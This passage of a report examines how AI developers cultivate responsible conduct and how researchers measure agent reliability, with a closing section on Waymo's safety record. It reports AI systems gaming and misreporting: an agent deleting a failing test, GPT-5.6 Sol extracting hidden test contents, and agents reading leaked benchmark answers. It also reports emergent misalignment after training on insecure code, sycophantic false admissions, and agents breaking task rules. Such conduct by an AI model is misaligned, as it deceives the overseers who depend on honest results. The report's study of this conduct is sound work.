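Anthropic argues that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to argue around. But it also says that rules can't cover every situation, and that following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be catastrophic, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It tries to cultivate judgement for nearly everything else, and explains its reasons.

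One of those reasons concerns how training generalises. Suppose developers trained a model always to recommend professional help when somebody mentions a painful emotion, even when this would not help. Anthropic worries that the model would learn a broader lesson, that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Stuart Dreyfus thought people who retreat to the safety of rules stop improving, whereas Anthropic worries that this retreat would become part of the model's character.

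For difficult cases, Anthropic suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, then adjusting for the ways Claude differs from a person. Such a professional does careful work even if nobody will check it, stays within the scope of their authority, and is honest about their mistakes. This is almost exactly what *responsible conduct* means in this report. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, "take ownership of its mistakes" and learn from them as a mature adult would, without excessive anxiety. These are the marks of *taking* responsibility. Anthropic does not ask Claude to bear responsibility alone, since it describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude.

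Claude's constitution is used to teach judgement, although the Dreyfus brothers thought documents leave judgement out. Most of the constitution consists of what Polanyi called maxims, which presuppose some understanding. To follow "Do careful work even if nobody will check it", for example, a reader must already know something about careful work. A language model has already learned from millions of descriptions of careful and careless work, and the training uses the constitution to direct what it has learned. Claude generates conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes responses that fit it, and ranks alternative responses. Further training then makes responses like the higher-ranked ones more likely.

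Experiments on simpler versions give some evidence that this sort of training changes behaviour. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) reports on models trained with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it. For example, they no longer expressed a wish for power, although the principle did not mention power. But more detailed principles gave better control over particular harms. These results support Anthropic's mixture of general values and a few specific prohibitions.

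In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small public models to adopt eleven characters, ranging from deeply caring to malevolent, and compared this with instructing a model to play the part. The trained characters held up better than the instructed ones when somebody tried to talk the model out of them, and the models did about as well as before on standard tests of ability. The training worked as well for the malevolent character as for the caring one.

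*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that conduct generalises into something like character. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave malicious or alarming answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave people. In a second version, the examples contained the same code, but the user had asked for insecure code to teach a class on security. The model trained on these examples did not become malicious.

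This result is hard to explain if a model learns only the surface of its examples, since the assistant wrote the same code both times. The difference was in what the code implied about the assistant. The result therefore gives some support to Anthropic's theory of how training generalises. It is less encouraging about reliability, because 6,000 bad examples were enough to disturb a character that the developers had worked hard to produce.

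None of these three studies tested whether a model takes ownership of its mistakes, and asking the model provides little evidence. Anthropic does not treat Claude's agreement with the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on the document helped produce the agreement. Similarly, a model that says it cares about the consequences of its errors might be telling the truth, but after that training it would probably say so even if it were false.

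### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has studied a narrower part of ownership that is easier to check. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to report on its own conduct. After the model answers a question or finishes a task, it is asked to write a confession. It then lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, reports whether it followed each one in letter and in spirit, and mentions anything it was unsure about.

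The method depends on how the researchers reward the confession. For example, an agent told to make a program pass ten tests might be unable to fix the last fault and delete the last test instead. An automatic grader would find no failures and give it 1 point. If the agent's report could change that score, the agent would lose the point by admitting the trick, and training would teach it to hide what it did. OpenAI's researchers score the task and the confession separately. The agent keeps its point for the task whatever it confesses, and gets another if a second grader finds the confession honest, so it does best by telling the truth.

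The second grader can also make mistakes, so the method works only if telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that fools the grader. The researchers think this is usually true, especially for serious misconduct, and their results give some support for this.

The test tasks were designed to tempt the model into inventing facts, ignoring instructions, cheating on tests or pursuing a hidden aim. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. This figure is low partly because it counts every case in which the model behaved well as a success. The model would have failed to confess to about 9 per cent of its faults if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22 per cent if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

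Training made confessions only modestly more honest, because the model already often admitted its faults when asked directly. Most of the remaining failures seem to have been cases where it didn't know it had done anything wrong. A model that believes a false statement can't confess to having made it up. A nurse who misreads a label can't report a mistake she hasn't noticed either, but a conscientious nurse checks the label again because she knows she sometimes misreads them.

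An honest confession is responsible conduct and lets users know when to distrust an answer. But it falls short of taking responsibility in three observable ways. The model confesses only when asked, whereas the newly qualified nurse who gave a wrong dose reported it at once. The confession doesn't correct the bad answer, so in the example someone else has to restore the deleted test. And the model remains just as likely to delete a test in the future unless its developers retrain it using what they have learned.

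An engineer could remove each of these shortcomings. A system might confess unprompted, restore the test, and keep a record that changed how it worked the next day. Whether it would then be taking responsibility depends on what produced the behaviour, and the fact that confession was rewarded doesn't settle that. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but this doesn't mean they don't care about safety. The scheme removes a reason for silence, and many pilots have their own reasons to report. OpenAI's training uses the reward both to remove a reason for silence and to supply a reason to confess.

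Keshet would say that no reason of the model's own could be involved, because a language model has no standpoint from which to endorse or disavow what it produces. A confession at least has the form of a disavowal, and we can test whether it depends on what the model actually did or only imitates what people say when accused. Older models often failed this test. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a user reply to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions; it had learned to apologise whether or not it had made one.

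Confession training works against this habit, because a false admission is also dishonest and earns no reward. If a model admits to cheating when it has cheated and not otherwise, its admission is evidence of what it did, which a polite apology is not. A person who takes responsibility needs the same ability to tell their own faults from other people's complaints. They also care about the fault, and an accurate report of a deleted test doesn't show whether the system cared.

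## Measured reliability of AI agents

An AI agent's confession helps only if someone reads it, and people often use agents so that they don't have to watch the work. Anyone who hands over a job needs to know how often the agent will make mistakes, how bad they will be, and whether there will be any warning.

Developers mostly report one number, the share of test tasks that an agent completes. For example, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* cites OpenAI's figure of 72.6 per cent for its new model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Averages like this are useful for comparing models, but they leave out most of what matters when nobody will check the work.

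Suppose a hospital's agent merges duplicate patient records and gets 90 per cent of them right. If its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of getting eight in a row right is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

so it will more often than not spoil at least one. But if somebody lets it try the same record eight times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.1⁸, which is practically certain. Researchers call the chance that all eight succeed pass^8, and the chance that at least one does pass@8. Pass@8 suits a mathematician who can check eight attempted proofs and needs only one that works. The hospital needs pass^8, because a clerk who had to pick out the good attempt might as well merge the records herself.

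The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. An erratic agent might have a 90 per cent chance of handling any given record correctly. A predictable one might always succeed with nine records in ten and always fail with the tenth, perhaps because the patient has a hyphenated surname. Both agents have a 43 per cent chance of handling eight different records without a mistake. But the hospital can discover the predictable agent's weakness by testing and send records with hyphenated surnames to a clerk, whereas it can't tell in advance which records the erratic agent will get wrong.

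### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most thorough attempt to measure these differences. It identifies four concerns that recur in how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. *Consistency* means that a system behaves the same way under the same conditions, *robustness* that it copes when conditions change, *predictability* that it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and *safety*, in the narrow sense used here, that its failures do limited harm. The paper divides these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which includes newer models and corrects some early mistakes.

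| Dimension | What the metric measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result on repeated attempts | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Similar mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Similar order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when the instruction is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
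| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration) | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Higher confidence in successes than failures (discrimination) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Combined accuracy of confidence (Brier score) | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent has to follow an airline's policies while handling simulated customers' requests for refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because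 an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so the remaining variation came mostly from small differences in how the computers did the arithmetic. They also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with 20 per cent probability, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules, for example by changing a booking without permission, charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

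Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models already coped well with failing tools and altered formats, but some had more trouble with requests reworded without a change in meaning, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Models made little progress in getting the same result each time or in distinguishing successes from failures.

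The improvement in overall reliability looks smaller on some scales than on others. The tracker's agents range from 16.7 to 80 per cent in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability, but the shortfall from perfect reliability more than halves, from 0.31 to 0.13. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think getting from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as getting from 90 to 99. This pattern is common in engineering, but two years of data can't confirm it for AI agents.

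### What counts as consistent

The preprint of the study contained a mistake in its main measure of consistency. For each task, the formula compared how much an agent's results varied with the greatest variation possible at that success rate. But it used the version of variance that statisticians use to estimate a larger population from a sample, which is bigger by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1) for *K* runs. With five runs, any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 5/4, or −0.25, which the researchers rounded up to 0. The corrected formula is

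consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded.

| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The old score was the proportion of tasks on which all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded in four of the five runs scored no better on that task than one that succeeded in two or three. The essay's statement that consistency ranges from 30 to 75 per cent predates the correction.

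On the new scores, an agent that tossed a coin on every task would sometimes get the same result five times by luck, and would average 0.2. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.85, which it would get if it always had the same result on about 81 per cent of tasks and tossed a coin on the rest. Current agents are therefore predictable on some tasks and erratic on others, and the erratic tasks are few enough for a quick trial to miss.

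An agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent. The least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7 per cent of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistency, the fifth highest of the fifteen agents. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be right, but smaller models may also be consistent partly because they fail at hard tasks every time.

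The robustness scores can be too high because they compare only the total number of tasks solved. If an agent solved 80 out of 100 tasks, then solved a different set of 80 when the tasks were reworded, it would get a perfect robustness score even though it now failed some tasks it had solved before.

Not every kind of consistency is desirable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varying the order of actions may be fine in creative work. A conscientious clerk might also check two similar files in different ways. Taking similar steps each time matters more if somebody has to audit the work, because an auditor who has learned to follow one procedure would have to start again with each new one.

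### Knowing when to ask for help

Predictability is the dimension closest to responsible conduct. A surgeon who refers a patient to someone better qualified needs to know which operations she can't do dependably, not just her overall success rate. Similarly, an agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate on average, but it also needs discrimination, which is the ability to distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.

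An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks to check. If it does 100 tasks and a clerk has time to check 20 at random, she will find about four of its 20 mistakes. She could find all 20 by checking the tasks with the lowest confidence if the agent were always less confident in its failures than in its successes.

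The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tracker's most accurate agent scores 0.54. Such an agent gets most things right, but its confidence would barely help the clerk tell its successes from its failures. This fits OpenAI's findings on confessions, where most of the remaining failures seemed to be mistakes the model had not detected.

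The summary score for predictability can obscure this problem because it uses only the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome. An agent that succeeded 80 per cent of the time and always reported 80 per cent confidence would get 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84, which equals the best score on the tracker. A constant estimate that matches the success rate also scores better as that rate rises from 80 to 95 per cent, so the measure depends partly on accuracy, although the researchers intended it to be independent.

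### Rare disasters

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score, for the good reason that an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1 per cent. But their safety score is itself an average:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity)

On this measure, a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that wiped a hospital's database in one task out of 100 would score 0.99, the same as an agent that made a minor slip in four tasks out of 100. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. It recommends also measuring whether people can recover from a failure and keep control of the system. With good backups, a hospital might recover from many mistakes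 that would otherwise ruin it.

According to the essay, an agent doing unsupervised, high-stakes work would need to be right between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent of the time before its unpredictability stopped mattering. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure. For a failure rate below one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. The τ-bench part of the study had 130 ordinary runs per agent, covering the same 26 tasks five times. That is enough runs to reveal poor reliability, but far too few to certify an agent as fit to work alone. Mobileye's engineers faced the same problem when they gave up on proving a car safe by driving it.

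### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its best-known measure, the *50 per cent time horizon*. This is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to four hours of human work, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

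METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times people on more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for 80 per cent success, which is much shorter.

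The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler model in 2025. Suppose that each extra minute of human work in a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, as each minute carries the same chance of decay for a radioactive atom. Then

chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The 80 per cent horizon would be about 32 per cent of the 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and the 99 per cent horizon would be about 1.4 per cent of it. This prediction can be compared with METR's tests of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 on its older set of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on a newer one.

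| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | – | – | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At most 19% |

If its failure rate were constant, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80 per cent horizon of about 1 hour 33 minutes, more than three times the actual figure. Both AI models fail on short tasks more often than Ord's model predicts from their 50 per cent horizons.

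The risk could still be constant within a given task. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces this pattern even if each has a constant failure rate. METR found direct evidence of such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its "50 per cent" success rate therefore reflected differences between tasks as well as chance.

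It is tempting to use these figures to work out how long a task an agent could do with 99 per cent reliability. For Opus 4.5, the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed curve:

| Assumption | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, matching the 50% horizon | About 4 minutes |
| Constant failure rate, matching the 80% horizon | About 73 seconds |
| METR's type of curve, matching both | About 7 seconds |

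METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, for which human times are hard to measure, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers on 2 per cent of tasks, even a perfect agent would score no more than 98 per cent. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower levels. Even if they do, a horizon that starts at seven seconds and doubles every four months would take about three years to reach an hour.

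The horizons are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remaining tasks could show where its ability ended. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on its current tasks are unreliable.

### When the agent cheats

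The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on what the evaluators counted as success. METR (2026) detected more cheating from this model than from any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed what was in the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

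| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not much more capable than competing models.

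Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model is able to do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But it is the right choice for someone deciding whether to hand over work, because a client who orders a program needs one that does more than pass the tests. Even the 11.3 hours could be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counted as success.

METR believes that the wording of the task and the surrounding instructions can also affect a model's cheating rate. A conscientious contractor might misunderstand an unclear brief, but she wouldn't need a warning against stealing the answers.

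The Princeton team had a related problem with GAIA. Its agents had access to a folder containing the answers, and they sometimes went straight to websites that had copies. File names also revealed which benchmark was being used. The team fixed these leaks and added a missing component, without which agents had failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. An agent's score also depends on the reliability of the test, and the agent may lose marks because of faults in the test.

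### Newer models and messier work

Automatically scored tests favour well-defined tasks, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work: 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them, and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

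If an agent has a 46 per cent chance of completing a three-hour task, a constant failure rate implies a 0.46², or 21 per cent, chance of completing a six-hour one. The actual figure is 35 per cent, which again suggests that the type of task matters as much as its length.

Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. An agent with an 11-hour horizon should succeed on well over half of three-hour tasks, so the gap is large. But the two sets of task lengths may not be comparable. METR times people who are new to a project, and it thinks an experienced employee would often finish sooner, so a task it counts as four hours might take OpenAI's own staff one or two. That would explain some of the gap, and the untidiness of real work probably explains much of the rest.

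Results for models released since September are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them led its index of AI capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, but this is harder when recognising success takes judgement.

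The analysis firm SemiAnalysis published an even harder test, GDPx, in November. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a report on a Turkish technology site, says the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 per cent. The test covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and gives agents up to eight hours for each task. Every model scored zero in law. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, models broke at least one rule they had been given. The low averages should be treated with some caution, because safety filters stopped some models from attempting certain tasks, and the tasks came from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so benefit if existing models do badly. The rule-breaking is more worrying, since an agent can follow the rules even when it can't finish the task.

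### Human-level reliability

People often say that an agent needs to be as reliable as a human. This could mean as reliable as a contractor on her first day, an employee who has done the job for ten years, or a department in which colleagues check each other's work.

METR compares AI models with contractors, skilled professionals who have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project and can't ask anyone who does. It calculates how long a task takes people mainly from their successful attempts. A 50 per cent horizon of four hours therefore means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that took people about four hours when they succeeded, but it doesn't show that people would succeed every time.

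Human error rates are known for some tests. When Grégoire Mialon and colleagues introduced GAIA in 2023, people answered about 92 per cent of the questions correctly. This figure probably overstates human accuracy, because the designers repaired or removed questions on which their annotators disagreed. In the original OSWorld test, published in 2024, computer science students completed about 72 per cent of the tasks, often using unfamiliar software. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, but this does not show that it matches human performance, because the two scores come from different versions of the test and an office worker who used the same software every day might have done much better than the students.

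Better human comparisons are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Two attempts are enough to estimate roughly how long a task takes, but not how often a competent person would fail.

Consistency is even harder to compare. A researcher can run an agent five times from the same starting point, but a person remembers the first attempt. People are also inconsistent. Goldberg's psychologists did slightly worse than formulas fitted to their own judgements, partly because their weighting of the same test scores varied from one patient to the next. An agent that gives different answers to the same question may therefore be no worse than the professional it replaces. However, a single model that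 handles all of a hospital's records will repeat its weakness in every one, whereas ten clerks might each have a different weakness.

The highest standards of reliability apply to whole systems of people and equipment, not to individuals. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No pilot or mechanic could achieve that alone. It depends on duplicate equipment, inspections, and procedures that give several people a chance to catch one person's mistake before it does any harm.

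Replacing people with a more reliable AI agent can still lead to more errors if a smaller share of its mistakes is caught. Suppose a hospital clerk makes a mistake in 5 per cent of records and a colleague catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, so 1 per cent of records end up wrong. The hospital then replaces both people with copies of an agent that makes mistakes in only 2 per cent of records. If the second copy tends to overlook the same things as the first and catches only 20 per cent of the mistakes, 1.6 per cent of records end up wrong.

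## The record of deployed machines

A machine at work can hurt people or destroy their data, whereas an agent that fails a test only loses a mark. Driverless cars have the best-documented record of any such machine, because their crashes can be compared with police records of crashes by people driving the same streets. AI agents now also work with real permissions, but there is no comparable count of how often employees in the same jobs make mistakes.

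### Comparing crash rates

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, with a benchmark drawn from police reports and state mileage figures. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly.

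The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, provides an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. The researchers had to deal with differences in what companies and people report. Until 2025, American regulators required companies to report any physical contact, even a scraped undercarriage. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police, including a third of those that injure someone.

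The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They discarded a quarter, mostly because a person was driving, the car was on private property, or the incident was not a crash. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 per cent of the rest to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles. Both figures exclude motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

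Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human rate was 4.06, which gives a ratio of 0.32. Almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's small number of crashes, so the 95 per cent interval is close to

ratio × exp(±1.96/√*n*)

where *n* is the number of Waymo crashes. With 64 crashes, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40. It is much wider for the rarer types.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
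|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Someone injured | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Hit side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Ran into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| No other vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Pedestrian struck | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The figures for cyclists are consistent with a rate anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. But it is clear that Waymo's cars seldom run into the vehicle in front, which is the kind of collision Mobileye's safe-distance formula is meant to prevent.

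Results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes over the same miles, three times the actual number. The overall result therefore does not come from Waymo driving mostly in safer cities.

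Speed is harder to rule out as an explanation. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes, which suggests that its cars did much more of their driving on slow streets. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not adjust for this. The injury figure also makes Waymo look somewhat safer, because about half of its cars in these crashes had no one inside who could be injured.

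Waymo has since published its own figures for 271 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about three crashes where 58 would be expected. Allowing for chance, the reduction is roughly 85 to 99 per cent, if the company's benchmark is fair.

An average driver is also a low standard for responsible conduct. The human figures include people who were drunk, asleep or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues point out that these figures show how people actually drive rather than how well they could. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related criticism, that comparing new cars full of sensors with everything else on the road mainly shows the value of automatic braking. If careful, sober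 drivers in modern cars crash 35 per cent as often as the average driver, the Institute's study could not distinguish them from Waymo's cars. Replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars would still prevent a lot of injuries, but that wouldn't show that the machine drives as a conscientious person would.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves on deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

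*P*(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

To be 95 per cent confident that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, we need enough miles without a death that cars with the human death rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of causing no deaths. The number of miles needed is *n* = 3.00/*r*, where *r* is the human death rate per mile, or about 275 million miles.

Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of this, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, according to *Data*, an Arizona news report, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road. Another car hit him and drove off, and he died in hospital. Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo was at fault, but comparisons of this kind count crashes regardless of fault, for human drivers as well.

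If there has been one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, the distance over which the human rate would give only a 5 per cent chance of one death or none. The requirement also depends on what we count. In the Institute's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is about twice Kalra and Paddock's figure, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver.

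| Fatal events so far | Miles needed at 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 275 million | 136 million |
| One | 435 million | 215 million |
| Two | 578 million | 285 million |

Measured against the national death rate, 271 million miles would be too few to show that the cars are less deadly than human drivers, even if there were no deaths. Measured against the involvement rate, that distance would be enough with one fatal crash but not with two. In the Institute's study, Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence, because cars as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

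Matching human drivers is also the easiest thing to show. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, would require data on about 96 deaths, because 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce that data, and by then they would be running different software.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can use them as a substitute measure. The reduction in serious injuries is encouraging, but it carries over to deaths only if the same kinds of crash cause both. Cars that drive mainly on slow city streets might prevent most serious injuries but leave us knowing little about crashes at motorway speeds.

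### School buses

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that in autumn 2025 a Waymo car stopped beside such a bus, then drove round the front of it while students were getting off. Waymo said that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle and that it kept a safe distance from the children.

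Most human drivers who see children climbing down from a stationary school bus know that they should wait, even if they can't see its flashing lights. This is the sort of case the Dreyfus brothers had in mind, because the rule about flashing lights is explicit, but it takes skill to recognise the situation when the lights are hidden.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation. Waymo told the agency that a software update had reached every affected car by 17 November 2025, and filed a formal recall in December. But the Austin school district's bus cameras kept recording violations. The district had documented 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school.

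On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. The agency's filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the update failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

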